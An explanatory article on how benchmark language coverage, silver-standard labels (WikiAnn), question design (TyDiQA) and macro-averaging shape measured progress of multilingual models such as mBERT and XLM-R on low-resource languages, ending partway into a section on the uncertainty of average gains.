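# Evaluating multilingual models on low-resource languages: how benchmark language coverage shapes measured progress

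## What does it mean for a model to improve across languages?

Multilingual language models are neural networks trained on text in many languages, often a hundred or more. Researchers evaluate them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. A multilingual benchmark repeats the same kind of test in several languages. Researchers usually average the scores across those languages, so "progress" means that the average went up. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages appear in no such benchmark. Low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data available for training, are the most likely to be missing.

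A real table makes the trouble with the average easy to see. Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, a benchmark of nine tasks and 40 languages, compared several models. One was mBERT, which Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Another was XLM-R, a later and larger model that Facebook AI trained on web text in 100 languages. Among the nine tasks is TyDiQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Over its eight languages other than English, the share of questions answered exactly right went from 41.5 percent with mBERT to 43.5 percent with XLM-R. That is a gain of two points, averaged over languages, and these are the scores behind it:

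| Language | mBERT | XLM-R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 45.8 | 61.9 | +16.1 |
| Bengali | 32.7 | 47.8 | +15.1 |
| Swahili | 37.9 | 48.1 | +10.2 |
| Finnish | 45.3 | 53.2 | +7.9 |
| Telugu | 38.4 | 43.6 | +5.2 |
| Russian | 38.8 | 42.1 | +3.3 |
| Arabic | 42.8 | 40.4 | −2.4 |
| Korean | 50.0 | 10.9 | −39.1 |
| Mean of the eight | 41.5 | 43.5 | +2.0 |

The overall gain was two points, but no individual language gained exactly that much. Six gained more, Arabic fell slightly, and Korean lost almost four fifths of its score. Someone choosing a model for Bengali speakers should therefore make the opposite choice from someone choosing for Korean speakers, and the overall figure doesn't help either of them.

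### How a multilingual model learns

Models like these learn in two stages. In pretraining, a training program blanks out some of the words in a huge body of unlabelled text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its guesses at the missing words. In fine-tuning, researchers train the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task. The English training sets in XTREME contain 20,000 sentences for finding names and 3,696 questions for TyDiQA.

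Before a multilingual model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into subword tokens, pieces such as "un", "break" and "able", from a fixed list that all the languages share. XLM-R has 250,000 pieces for its 100 languages. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, warn that such a list can favour some languages over others. But when they checked Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba, they found that between a quarter and a half of mBERT's pieces occurred in these languages, which they thought was reasonable coverage. Hu and colleagues suspect that tokenisation explains part of the weak results they saw in several language families.

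mBERT and XLM-R are multilingual encoders, which turn each token of a text into a vector (a list of numbers). A small extra layer converts those vectors into labels. Generative large language models, the sort behind chat assistants, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which encoders cannot do. Generative models have received most of the attention and computing power. *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest at a trillion parameters, while encoders typically have fewer than a billion. Encoders remain common for classification and search, where speed matters, and Hu and colleagues designed XTREME for them.

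For most tasks in most languages, labelled training data does not exist. Researchers commonly work around this with zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, in which they fine-tune a model on labelled examples in one source language, nearly always English, and then test it in target languages where it has seen no labelled examples. Transfer works to some extent because pretraining on many languages tends to give words with similar meanings similar vectors, so what the model learns about English names partly carries over to Swahili names. Cross-lingual alignment methods try to strengthen that similarity directly, often by training on translated sentences.

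Zero-shot results sometimes depend on labelled data in the target language. Some teams save several versions of a model during training, then use labelled development data in each target language to pick the best version for that language. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this practice in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, the paper that introduced XLM-R. An older model's accuracy on a test of sentence understanding was 71.3 percent when they picked a version for each language and 70.7 percent when they used one version for all languages. The 0.6-point difference is small but not negligible when the claimed improvement is two points.

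### Two tasks and their scores

Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text and sorting them by type. Given "Amina Yusuf joined the World Health Organization in Nairobi", a correct system marks a person, an organisation and a place. XTREME tests this with WikiAnn, a collection drawn from Wikipedia whose labels are silver-standard, meaning that an automatic system produced them, not human annotators. Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) complain in *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* that papers sometimes don't mention that the labels are silver-standard.

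In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a passage and must mark the part of the passage that answers the question. If the question is when a bridge opened and the passage reads "The bridge opened on 4 May 1932, two years late", the correct answer is "4 May 1932". TyDiQA tests this with questions that people wrote separately in each language without seeing the answers.

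The standard score for names is F1. Suppose a text contains 10 names, and a model marks 8 stretches of text, of which 6 are correct in both extent and type. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the real names that it found, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Papers usually multiply F1 by 100, so 0.67 is reported as 67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well by marking everything as a name. Scoring by whole entities is also strict, because a model that marks only "Health Organization" in "World Health Organization" gets one false negative and one false positive.

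Question answering has two scores, exact match and F1. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 here measures how many words the two share. If the reference is "4 May 1932" and the model marks "on 4 May 1932", exact match is 0. But three of the model's four words are right and it has all three words of the reference, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86.

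The choice between exact match and F1 can change the sign of a result. In the table above, XLM-R loses 2.4 points on Arabic by exact match. On the same questions, it gains 5.4 points by F1, from 62.2 to 67.6. Its Arabic answers overlapped more with the correct ones overall but matched them exactly less often. Over all eight languages, the gain is 2.0 points by exact match and 6.6 by F1.

### The average and the transfer gap

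The average over languages, or macro-average, is the mean of the per-language scores. Each of n languages has a weight of 1/n, regardless of how many people speak it or how many test items it has. For example, the TyDiQA test sets in XTREME range from 323 to 2,719 questions, but each language's score has equal weight in the average.

Whether to include English in the mean is largely a matter of convention. Hu and colleagues include it and report TyDiQA averages of 43.9 for mBERT and 45.0 for XLM-R. Including English reduces the gain from 2.0 points to 1.1, because XLM-R did worse than mBERT in English too. Drops like the one in Korean also occur on WikiAnn, where XLM-R's average over 40 languages is 3.2 points higher than mBERT's but its score is lower in 10 of them. Urdu rose from 36.9 to 56.4, while Yoruba fell from 44.9 to 33.6.

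Hu and colleagues at least printed every score in an appendix, but headline figures are quoted without those scores. In their abstract, Conneau and colleagues report a gain of 2.4 points in named entity recognition, and only the results table makes clear that this is a mean over English, Dutch, Spanish and German. Marone and colleagues report that mmBERT, an encoder trained on more than 1,800 languages, beats the smaller version of XLM-R on XTREME, also by 2.4 points. That margin is a mean over eight tasks, each already a mean over languages, and their results table shows no individual language. It does show that mmBERT scores 4.0 points higher on TyDiQA and 3.2 points lower on WikiAnn.

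Multilingual models are still sometimes compared only on the languages they cover. For example, *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) claims a win on XTREME for its 46-language encoder "over the languages it covers", which excludes any XTREME language outside those 46.

A second summary figure is the transfer gap, the English score minus the mean score of the other languages. On TyDiQA, the gap is about 22 points for mBERT (63.6 − 41.5) and about 13 for XLM-R (56.8 − 43.5). Most of the difference comes from XLM-R's lower English score, which fell by 6.8 points while the mean of the other languages rose by 2.0. Hu and colleagues caution that each language in TyDiQA and WikiAnn has its own test set, so scores in two languages are not directly comparable, and part of any gap may reflect harder or easier questions.

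On WikiAnn, mBERT scores 62.2 on average with English labels only, 77.9 with 1,000 labelled examples in the target language, and 88.3 with the full training sets. Replacing mBERT with XLM-R in the zero-shot setting added 3.2 points, about a fifth of the 15.7 points gained with the 1,000 labelled examples.

### What "low-resource" can mean

Claims of progress often single out low-resource languages, but the term has no settled meaning. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, went through the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers on language processing and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, with from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers that use the term, found that lack of data was the most common criterion. Others included missing software, few speakers, and exclusion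 from schools or government.

Researchers who define "low-resource" by the amount of data measure that data in different ways. Wu and Dredze use the size of a language's Wikipedia, since mBERT was trained on Wikipedia text. They take the base-2 logarithm of the archive's size in megabytes, so each additional point means the archive is twice as large. English scores 14 and Yoruba 3. Another measure is the amount or share of a model's pretraining text in that language. XLM-R's corpus has 55.6 billion tokens of English and 8 million of Oromo.

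The most widely used scale comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They placed about 2,500 languages on two axes, the number of Wikipedia pages (unlabelled data) and the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues, and divided the result into six resource classes:

| Class | Example languages | Number of languages | Share |
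|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 88.17% |
| 1 | Cherokee, Navajo | 222 | 8.93% |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.76% |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.13% |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 0.72% |
| 5 | English, Spanish | 7 | 0.28% |

The classes are based on how many datasets a language has, regardless of their size, because tasks need very different amounts of data. They are a useful but coarse shorthand. Massoud and Ahmadi scored languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, including corpora, models and dictionaries, and found that the classes account for 61 percent of the variation in the scores. Scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60. The classes also have no fixed cutoff for "low-resource". *CrossSum* (2021), a dataset for summarising across languages, applies the term to languages below class 3, so Swahili is low-resource and Bengali is in the middle.

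How well-resourced a language appears can depend heavily on which corpus is counted. Mongolian has about 6 million tokens in Wikipedia and 248 million in CommonCrawl, the web archive used to pretrain XLM-R. On Wu and Dredze's scale, the extra text raises it from 5, alongside Swahili and Nepali, to roughly 10, the level of Dutch and Arabic. This partly overstates Mongolian's gain, because the other languages have more web text too. Dutch has about 5 billion tokens in the same corpus, twenty times as many as Mongolian, which makes up little more than 0.1% of XLM-R's pretraining text. Mongolian is therefore no longer poor in absolute terms, but it is still poor relative to other languages. The absolute amount matters if the concern is too little text to learn from, while the relative amount matters if the concern is too little weight in a shared model.

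Which languages count as low-resource can also depend on the measure, even within a single study. *Enhancing Cross-lingual Sentence Embedding for Low-resource Languages with Word Alignment* (2024) uses two measures for the same 36 languages. Tagalog, Javanese, Swahili, Malayalam, Telugu and Marathi are low-resource by number of Wikipedia articles. Kazakh, Telugu, Georgian and Javanese are low-resource by number of translated sentence pairs in the training data. Only Telugu and Javanese are on both lists.

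Lignos and colleagues prefer "lower-resourced", to stress that resourcing is a matter of degree and depends on the task. Inuktitut, for example, has a large collection of translated government text but very little labelled data for other tasks. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that "low-resource" sounds like a permanent trait, while "low-resourced" describes a state that a language can leave, as Arabic has.

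A claim of improvement on low-resource languages can rest on very few of them. When Conneau and colleagues compare high-resource and low-resource languages in their pretraining experiments, they use the average of Swahili and Urdu for the low-resource group. Those two have 275 million and 730 million tokens in XLM-R's corpus, both more than Mongolian. Gains on them are real, but they are weak evidence of gains on Oromo, and weaker still for languages with almost no web text. For most languages, nobody could check whether a model had improved. Massoud and Ahmadi looked for 8,168 languages in nine multilingual benchmarks and found 210 in at least one.

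## Which languages are in WikiAnn and TyDiQA, and what do their tests measure?

The original WikiAnn covers 282 languages because a program labelled the text, while TyDiQA covers only 11 because people wrote every question and marked every answer. XTREME uses 40 of the WikiAnn languages and nine of the TyDiQA ones. Languages with little data were excluded at several points, sometimes because they didn't meet a minimum sample size.

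### Name labels from Wikipedia links

Wikipedia's editors connect the article about Nairobi in one language to the articles about Nairobi in other languages. They also turn words inside an article into links to further articles. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-lingual Name Tagging and Linking for 282 Languages*, used such links to carry name labels from English into the other languages. With Nairobi as the example, the method goes roughly like this:

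1. The program works out that the English article "Nairobi" is about a place. It gets help from a knowledge base, a database that records facts such as "Nairobi is a city".
2. A cross-lingual link joins the English article to the Swahili one, so the Swahili article gets the label "location" too.
3. Wherever the text of a Swahili article links some words to the Nairobi article, the program marks those words as the name of a location.
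4. Editors don't link every name, so many names remain unmarked. To find more, the program uses self-training: it trains a tagger on the labels it already has, runs the tagger on further text, and learns from the output.

Pan and colleagues also selected data by topic, and they used the links to learn word endings and translations. For example, the Finnish for "in Helsinki" is "Helsingissä", and a link from that word to the article titled "Helsinki" reveals the ending "-ssä". The titles of articles linked across languages supply pairs of translated words.

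Each word in the output is tagged B if it is the first word of a name, I if it is a later word of the same name, or O if it is outside any name. The B and I tags also include the type of name, so "Amina Yusuf joined" is tagged B-person, I-person, O.

Errors in each step carry over to the next. If the program gets the type of an English article wrong, the error can reach every language that has an article on the same subject. Self-training can make errors worse, since the tagger learns partly from its own predictions. Speakers of almost all the languages had no part in building the data, as Lignos and colleagues point out, so there was little chance of anyone noticing the errors.

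### From 282 languages to 176

The copy of WikiAnn in the popular Hugging Face library has 176 languages. It comes from *Massively Multilingual Transfer for NER* (2019), in which Rahimi, Li and Cohn trained one name tagger for each of 41 languages and tested ways of combining 40 taggers to label text in the remaining language. They were not trying to build a benchmark for comparing languages, and they chose the 41 because another project had already published word vectors for them. The 41 are mostly European. They include Afrikaans, Tamil, Tagalog and Malay, but no Niger-Congo languages, such as Swahili or Yoruba.

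Rahimi and colleagues found the labels "highly skewed". In most languages, locations far outnumber people and organisations. They therefore built balanced training, development and test sets. Lignos and colleagues reconstructed the rule behind the 176-language release:

1. Sort a language's sentences into three groups by the type of the last name in each sentence.
2. Take the size of the smallest group, m, and draw m sentences from each group. This gives a pool of 3m sentences.
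3. If the pool is large enough, make training, development and test sets of 10,000 sentences each. If not, try 1,000 each, and then 100 each.
4. If the pool cannot fill three sets of 100, drop the language.

A language gets three sets of s sentences only if it has at least s sentences ending in its rarest type of name. Suppose a language has 50,000 sentences ending in a location, 4,000 ending in a person and 900 ending in an organisation. Taking 900 of each type gives a pool of 2,700 sentences, short of the 3,000 needed for three sets of 1,000. The language therefore gets three sets of 100, and 54,600 of its 54,900 sentences are discarded.

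Hausa and Wolof dropped out because each had too few names of one type. Wolof has 1,196 sentences in the original WikiAnn, more than Amharic (1,032) or Igbo (937), which both stayed in. Hausa has 489.

The remaining languages with the least data have very small tests. Amharic, Igbo and Kinyarwanda each have between 937 and 1,517 sentences in total, only enough for the 100-sentence sets. Their WikiAnn sentences contain little more than one name each on average, so a test has roughly 100 to 115 names, and finding one more raises recall by almost one percentage point.

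Balancing is reasonable, since on the raw data a model could do well by being good at place names and little else. But the three types are not equally common in ordinary text, so the balanced tests no longer resemble it. Lignos and colleagues also warn that many users of the Hugging Face copy may not realise that it has less data than the original. The 41 languages in the 2019 experiments went through a different procedure, which would explain why English has 20,000 training sentences when the rule allows 10,000.

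### How good are the labels?

Lignos and colleagues looked at the English part of WikiAnn, where the labels should be most accurate. They found "Independently released" and "If I were a boy" labelled as organisations, "were promoted" as a location, and "range has expanded" as a person. The hundreds of such errors they identified make up less than 1 percent of the English data. They argue that these errors shouldn't be dismissed as noise, because human annotators don't typically make them, and that a human-labelled set also comes with a measure of how often annotators agree, which indicates how hard the task is.

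A silver-standard test can count a correct answer as an error: if the labelling program failed to mark a village in a sentence, a model that finds the village gets a false positive. Lignos and colleagues conclude that a WikiAnn score can only measure how closely a model reproduces the automatic labels. A gain of several points in English, where visible errors are rare, probably still reflects better name finding. This is less certain for languages where nobody has counted the errors.

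They did examine seven African languages more closely, and the more serious problem there is the text. Many of the "sentences" consist of one name and nothing else. They also tested whether WikiAnn helps as extra training data. For each language, they trained XLM-R on MasakhaNER, a collection of news text in ten African languages that people labelled by hand. They then trained it again on MasakhaNER and WikiAnn together, and tested both versions on MasakhaNER, averaging ten runs each time:

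| Language | WikiAnn sentences | Consist of a single name | F1, MasakhaNER only | F1, with WikiAnn added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 1,032 | 37% | 70.63 | 69.02 | −1.61 |
| Hausa | 489 | 46% | 90.54 | 90.03 | −0.51 |
| Igbo | 937 | 61% | 86.37 | 85.44 | −0.93 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,517 | 77% | 73.89 | 72.14 | −1.75 |
| Swahili | 7,589 | 41% | 87.90 | 88.16 | +0.26 |
| Wolof | 1,196 | 52% | 68.12 | 68.18 | +0.06 |
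| Yoruba | 3,438 | 66% | 78.23 | 79.25 | +1.02 |

About half of the sentences in the seven languages are a single name. Someone who has never heard of Kisumu can tell that it is a place from "She flew to Kisumu on Monday", but not from "Kisumu" alone. To identify the type of name in these lines, a model must have already learned the name, but it can get the boundaries right by marking the whole line.

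Adding WikiAnn lowered F1 by 0.49 points on average. The losses in Amharic and Igbo are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none of the gains are. When Lignos and colleagues instead pooled the human-labelled data of all ten MasakhaNER languages, F1 rose in nine of them, by up to 3.1 points in Yoruba. They take this as a sign that WikiAnn's labels are very noisy, and they doubt benchmarks that treat those labels as gold-standard. But MasakhaNER is news and WikiAnn is fragments of an encyclopaedia, so the mismatch in style could have caused some of the drop even if every label were correct. The experiment also tests WikiAnn as training data, whereas XTREME uses its non-English parts as test data.

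Names that are the same in English raise another problem. Hu and colleagues split the names in WikiAnn's development sets into those that also occur in the English training data and those that don't. In Swahili, mBERT labelled 96.3 percent of the shared names correctly and 66.6 percent of the others. In Indonesian the figures were 89.4 and 58.0, and in German 88.3 and 80.2. In most languages other than Swahili and Basque, names that are short, frequent or in Latin script are about as easy as the shared ones, so the gap may not come from memory of English. A Swahili score therefore depends partly on how many of the test names also occur in the English training data.

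Automatic name collections can also contain English names labeled as another language. In Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, Lignos and colleagues found 25,222 names listed as Inuktitut, of which 97 percent were identical to the English and 429 were in the official Inuktitut syllabic script. They didn't make the same count for WikiAnn, but they warn that copied English names make transfer from English look easier than it is, and this applies to any automatic name collection.

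WikiAnn's Thai scores are implausibly low. In XTREME, XLM-R gets an F1 of 1.3 on Thai names and mBERT gets 3.6. Yet XLM-R scores 74.2 on Thai in XQuAD, one of XTREME's other question-answering tests, close to its average there of 76.6. A model that can answer questions about Thai passages should be able to find more of the names in Thai text. The likely cause is that Thai has no spaces between words, so the dataset may split the text in a way that doesn't suit the models. *XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021), the successor to XTREME, stopped supplying pre-split words for this task, but XLM-R still scored only 1.5 on Thai. Leaving Thai out of XTREME's 40 languages would raise XLM-R's WikiAnn average from 65.4 to 67.0, but would barely change its lead over mBERT, because both models do so badly on Thai.

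WikiAnn is usually defended as the only option for many languages, and Lignos and colleagues agree that it is likely better than nothing where no human labels exist. This defence weakens as human-labelled sets appear. MasakhaNER covers Swahili and Yoruba, for which XTREME uses WikiAnn. LORELEI, an American defence research programme, funded language packs in 31 languages, but only seven were available to the general public by November 2021, at 200 dollars each for non-members of the distributor. WikiAnn is probably still the only option for most of its 176 languages, and in those languages a large gain is weak evidence of progress and a small gain is almost no evidence.

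### Questions from people who didn't know the answer

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) wanted the questions in *TyDi QA* to resemble those that real users ask. They showed each question writer the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article in the writer's language. The writer then asked something that they wanted to know and that the snippet didn't answer. The question could have little to do with the snippet. For example, after reading "Apple is a fruit", a writer might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of.

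Next, the team ran a Google search for each question, restricted to Wikipedia in the question's language, and took the top article. An annotator looked for a paragraph that answered the question and then for the shortest stretch of text that answered it, ideally one to three words. If the article had no answer, the annotator recorded that. Native speakers checked samples of the questions for fluency. A separate group of annotators checked the questions and short answers in the development and test sets, except in Finnish and Swahili. Experts who reviewed 200 Finnish and Russian examples judged 93 percent of the short answers correct.

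A person who writes a question while looking at the answer tends to reuse its words, so a model can find the answer by matching words, without understanding much. Clark and colleagues counted how many words a question shares with the text around its answer, leaving out very common words. In English the average was 0.38 for TyDiQA, whose question writers had not seen the answers, and 1.52 for XQuAD, whose writers had. In Russian the averages were 0.16 and 1.13. Writing questions directly in each language also avoids the focus on English-speaking concerns that translated questions tend to have. For example, one Bengali question asks what sapodilla, a tropical fruit, tastes like.

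The 11 languages belong to nine families. Clark and colleagues chose them to differ in grammar and in the amount of data available, and they describe their goal as question answering in "roughly the world's top 100 languages". The table gives the size of each language's Wikipedia in December 2019, as Hu and colleagues report it, and how often the article contained a paragraph that answered the question:

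| Language | Wikipedia articles (millions) | Article had an answer | In the gold-passage version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.98 | 50% | yes |
| Russian | 1.58 | 64% | yes |
| Japanese | 1.18 | 41% | no |
| Arabic | 1.02 | 76% | yes |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 38% | yes |
| Finnish | 0.47 | 49% | yes |
| Korean | 0.47 | 26% | yes |
| Thai | 0.13 | 54% | no |
| Bengali | 0.08 | 38% | yes |
| Telugu | 0.07 | 28% | yes |
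| Swahili | 0.05 | 24% | yes |

Which languages count as low-resource depends on the measure. Swahili, Telugu and Bengali are the low-resource languages by Wikipedia size, each with fewer than 100,000 articles. Clark and colleagues name Bengali and Swahili as languages with very little parallel text. Swahili falls below class 3 on the resource-class scale, while Bengali and Indonesian are in the middle. Telugu has the most labelled questions in TyDiQA, with 24,558 training examples against 9,211 for English, but these don't help it in the zero-shot setting, where models train only on English questions.

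XTREME uses the gold-passage version of TyDiQA, a simplified form of the test. This version gives the model only the paragraph that contains the answer, rather than a whole article to search, and leaves out questions without an answer. Clark and colleagues also removed Thai and Japanese, which left nine languages, because the lack of spaces between words broke some existing software.

The simplified test is much easier. After training on TyDiQA data in all the languages, mBERT averages 50.5 F1 when it has to find the short answer in a full article and 79.0 when it gets the right paragraph, though the two scores use slightly different rules. In Swahili it scores 49.7 and 81.9. The simplified test also drops questions that the article returned by the search doesn't answer. Such questions matter most in low-resource languages, and they make up three quarters of the Swahili questions. A high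 score on the remaining quarter shows that the model can read Swahili, but someone who asks a question in Swahili will more often find that nobody has written the answer down, or that the search didn't reach it.

The gold-passage test sets differ greatly in size, so some scores are much less certain than others. If a model answers 45 percent of n questions exactly right, the standard error of its score is √(0.45 × 0.55 / n). For the smallest test set, with 323 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 5.4 points either way. For the largest, with 2,719, the margin is 1.9 points. Comparisons between two models on the same questions are somewhat more precise, but a difference of two or three points on the smallest test set may well be due to chance.

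### Why a score in Finnish says little about a score in Telugu

Scores in two languages can't be compared, partly because the questions differ. Clark and colleagues point out that the annotators and the amount and quality of Wikipedia text also differ between languages.

On TyDiQA, XLM-R scores 71.5 F1 in English, lower than in Indonesian and one point higher than in Finnish, even though it trains on the task only in English. On XTREME's other question-answering tests, English is far ahead of the other languages, with F1 scores of 86.5 and 83.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that TyDiQA's Indonesian and Finnish passages may be less complex.

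Clark and colleagues estimated how well people do on the gold-passage questions by holding back one annotator's answer and scoring it against the answers of the others. The next table sets those estimates beside XLM-R's zero-shot scores from XTREME:

| Language | XLM-R F1 | Human F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 77.4 | 92.0 | 14.6 |
| English | 71.5 | 84.2 | 12.7 |
| Finnish | 70.5 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
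| Telugu | 70.1 | 97.1 | 27.0 |
| Arabic | 67.6 | 85.8 | 18.2 |
| Russian | 67.0 | 96.3 | 29.3 |
| Swahili | 66.1 | 92.0 | 25.9 |
| Bengali | 64.0 | 94.8 | 30.8 |
| Korean | 31.9 | 82.0 | 50.1 |

XLM-R scores about the same in Finnish (70.5) and Telugu (70.1), but it is 27 points below human performance in Telugu and 16.5 below in Finnish, because people agree with each other far more in Telugu. Its scores in Russian and Arabic are also similar, though the human scores for those languages differ by more than ten points. English has the second-lowest human score of the nine languages, which partly explains why models do worse in it than expected. The human scores are also estimates. When a question has several good answers, annotators can disagree without anyone being wrong, which lowers the human score.

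The ranking of languages also depends on the model. In XTREME-R, mT5, a much larger model than XLM-R, did best in Swahili, with 87.2 F1, ahead of English at 83.1. For XLM-R, Swahili ranks seventh of nine in the table above. If some fixed property of the Swahili questions made them hard or easy, Swahili's rank would probably be more similar for the two models.

Scores can also change when an experiment is repeated. A year after XTREME, Ruder and colleagues ran mBERT and XLM-R on TyDiQA again. In Korean, XLM-R went from 26.9 F1 points behind mBERT, a gap that corresponded to its collapse in exact match, to 0.4 points ahead. Its lead in Telugu shrank from 20.5 points to 12.9. Its mean gain over mBERT across the eight languages other than English hardly changed, from 6.6 points to 6.7. XLM-R's failure in Korean was therefore probably an accident of the first run or its setup, and it did not show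 in the average.

Comparing two models within one language avoids the problem of unequal tests, since both models face the same questions. Averaging the gains across languages brings back some of the problem, because it counts a five-point gain in Finnish, which closes almost a third of the distance to the human score, as equal to a five-point gain in Telugu, which closes less than a fifth. TyDiQA has human scores for comparison, but Hu and colleagues could give none for WikiAnn because a program made the labels, so nobody knows what a perfect reader of Yoruba would score on the Yoruba test.

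### How XTREME chose its languages

Hu and colleagues set out six principles for their benchmark, and two of them concern languages directly. They preferred tasks that cover as many languages and language families as possible. They also required "sufficient monolingual data", meaning enough text in a language for a model to learn something useful in pretraining. They used the number of Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for the amount of text online, and selected languages as follows:

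1. Start with the 100 largest Wikipedias by number of articles, as of December 2019.
2. Keep every language that appears in at least three of the benchmark's datasets. This gave 19 languages, most of them Indo-European or major world languages.
3. Add 21 languages that appear in at least one dataset and come from less represented families, with two languages per family where possible.

The selection procedure left 40 languages, counting English, all of them among WikiAnn's 176. It removed none of TyDiQA's nine gold-passage languages. The first step, which kept only languages with the 100 largest Wikipedias, removed at least 76 of WikiAnn's languages. The benchmark uses Wikipedia size as a stand-in for how much text a language has, so by that measure the languages removed in this step have the least text. The smallest Wikipedia still represented is Yoruba's, with about 30,000 articles.

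The rule is reasonable because XTREME tests what models learn in pretraining, and a model can hardly have learned a language it has never seen. The rule was also meant to ensure that every model in the comparison covered every language, and the paper notes as a benefit that mBERT and XLM already cover the top 100. Step 3 is meant to reduce the dominance of European languages, and without it XTREME would not include Yoruba, Burmese or Georgian. But because of the rule, XTREME cannot show how well a model does in a language that is absent or nearly absent from its pretraining data. An average over its 40 languages describes performance on languages with relatively more data, even when the paper reporting it is about low-resource languages.

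For mBERT on TyDiQA, the correlation between a language's score and its number of Wikipedia articles is 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This suggests that including the excluded smaller languages would have lowered the average. On WikiAnn the correlation is only 0.35. Hu and colleagues think this is because models can't make full use of their pretraining on tasks that label individual words. Noisy labels, single-name sentences and international names could also produce the weak correlation, so WikiAnn may be a poor test of how data size affects performance.

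XTREME's claim to cover 40 languages also depends heavily on WikiAnn, the only one of its nine tasks that tests all 40 and the only one with any score for Burmese. The benchmark's widest coverage therefore comes from automatic labels, while TyDiQA, whose answers were annotated by humans, covers nine languages.

XTREME-R added ten languages: Haitian Creole, Cusco Quechua, Wolof, Lithuanian, Punjabi, Gujarati, Polish, Ukrainian, Azerbaijani and Romanian. Polish and Ukrainian have more than a million Wikipedia articles each, and Wolof has about 2,000. TyDiQA stayed at nine languages. WikiAnn rose to 47 in the summary of tasks, although the detailed results list 48, counting English. Haitian Creole and Wolof are the two languages without a WikiAnn score. Wolof has none because the balanced splits of 2019 dropped all 1,196 Wolof sentences, which lacked one type of name.

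The ten added languages made the benchmark larger but not more varied. Ruder and colleagues measure family diversity by dividing the number of language families by the number of languages, and this index fell from 0.38 to 0.34. They acknowledge that the benchmark has few languages from Africa and the Americas, and attribute this to a lack of labelled datasets.

To cover more languages, they paid for translations of simple question templates, such as "Ben is smaller than Frank. Who is less small?", and tested XLM-R in 50 languages. The average error rate was 23.7 percent in English, 83.0 in Swahili, 98.5 in Hausa and 100 in Wolof. The templates are artificial, and XLM-R does badly on some of them even in high-resource languages (80.2 percent errors in Japanese). Still, it fails almost completely in Hausa and Wolof, the two languages that the balanced version of WikiAnn left out.

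## How does the choice of languages change the average gain?

The average gain of a new model over an old one is the mean of its gains in the individual languages. If g₁ is the new model's score minus the old model's score in language 1, and so on up to language n, then

average gain = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

If a method adds 5 points in one language and changes nothing elsewhere, it raises the average over TyDiQA's eight non-English languages by 5/8 = 0.63 points. It raises the average over the 39 non-English languages that XTREME takes from WikiAnn by 5/39 = 0.13 points, though speakers of the improved language benefit equally in both cases.

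When a benchmark covers few languages, a single language can change the average gain substantially. In the comparison of mBERT and XLM-R on TyDiQA, XLM-R's exact match was 2.0 points higher on average. Excluding Korean, where XLM-R's score collapsed in that run, would raise the gain to 7.9 points, while excluding Indonesian instead would reduce it to zero.

The number of languages in a task also affects how much each one weighs in a benchmark's overall score, which is usually a mean over tasks. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* that only three of XTREME-R's ten tasks cover more than 15 languages. In the original XTREME, the question-answering task MLQA covers seven languages and WikiAnn covers 40. If XTREME's nine tasks count equally, a 10-point gain in one MLQA language adds 10/(9 × 7) = 0.16 to the overall score. The same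 gain in Burmese, which only WikiAnn tests, adds 10/(9 × 40) = 0.03.

### An invented example

A hypothetical method raises scores by 2 points in every language with plenty of training text and lowers them by 1 point in every other language. The table applies it to three invented tests, which have as many languages as the gold-passage version of TyDiQA, XTREME and the 176-language release of WikiAnn. The split between the two groups of languages is also invented.

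| Languages in the test | Well-supplied | Other | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 2 | (14 − 2)/9 = +1.33 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | (60 − 10)/40 = +1.25 |
| 176 | 40 | 136 | (80 − 136)/176 = −0.32 |

The method is the same in all three rows, but its average gain is positive in two and negative in the third. Going from nine languages to 40 hardly changes the average, because about three quarters of the languages are well supplied in both tests. If p is the share of well-supplied languages, the average gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one third. More generally, if a method gains a points in one group of languages and loses b points in the rest, its average gain is zero when the first group makes up b/(a + b) of the languages.

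### How certain is an average gain?

Even with a well-balanced list of languages, the average gain is uncertain because tests have few items, training is partly random, and the tested languages are only a sample.

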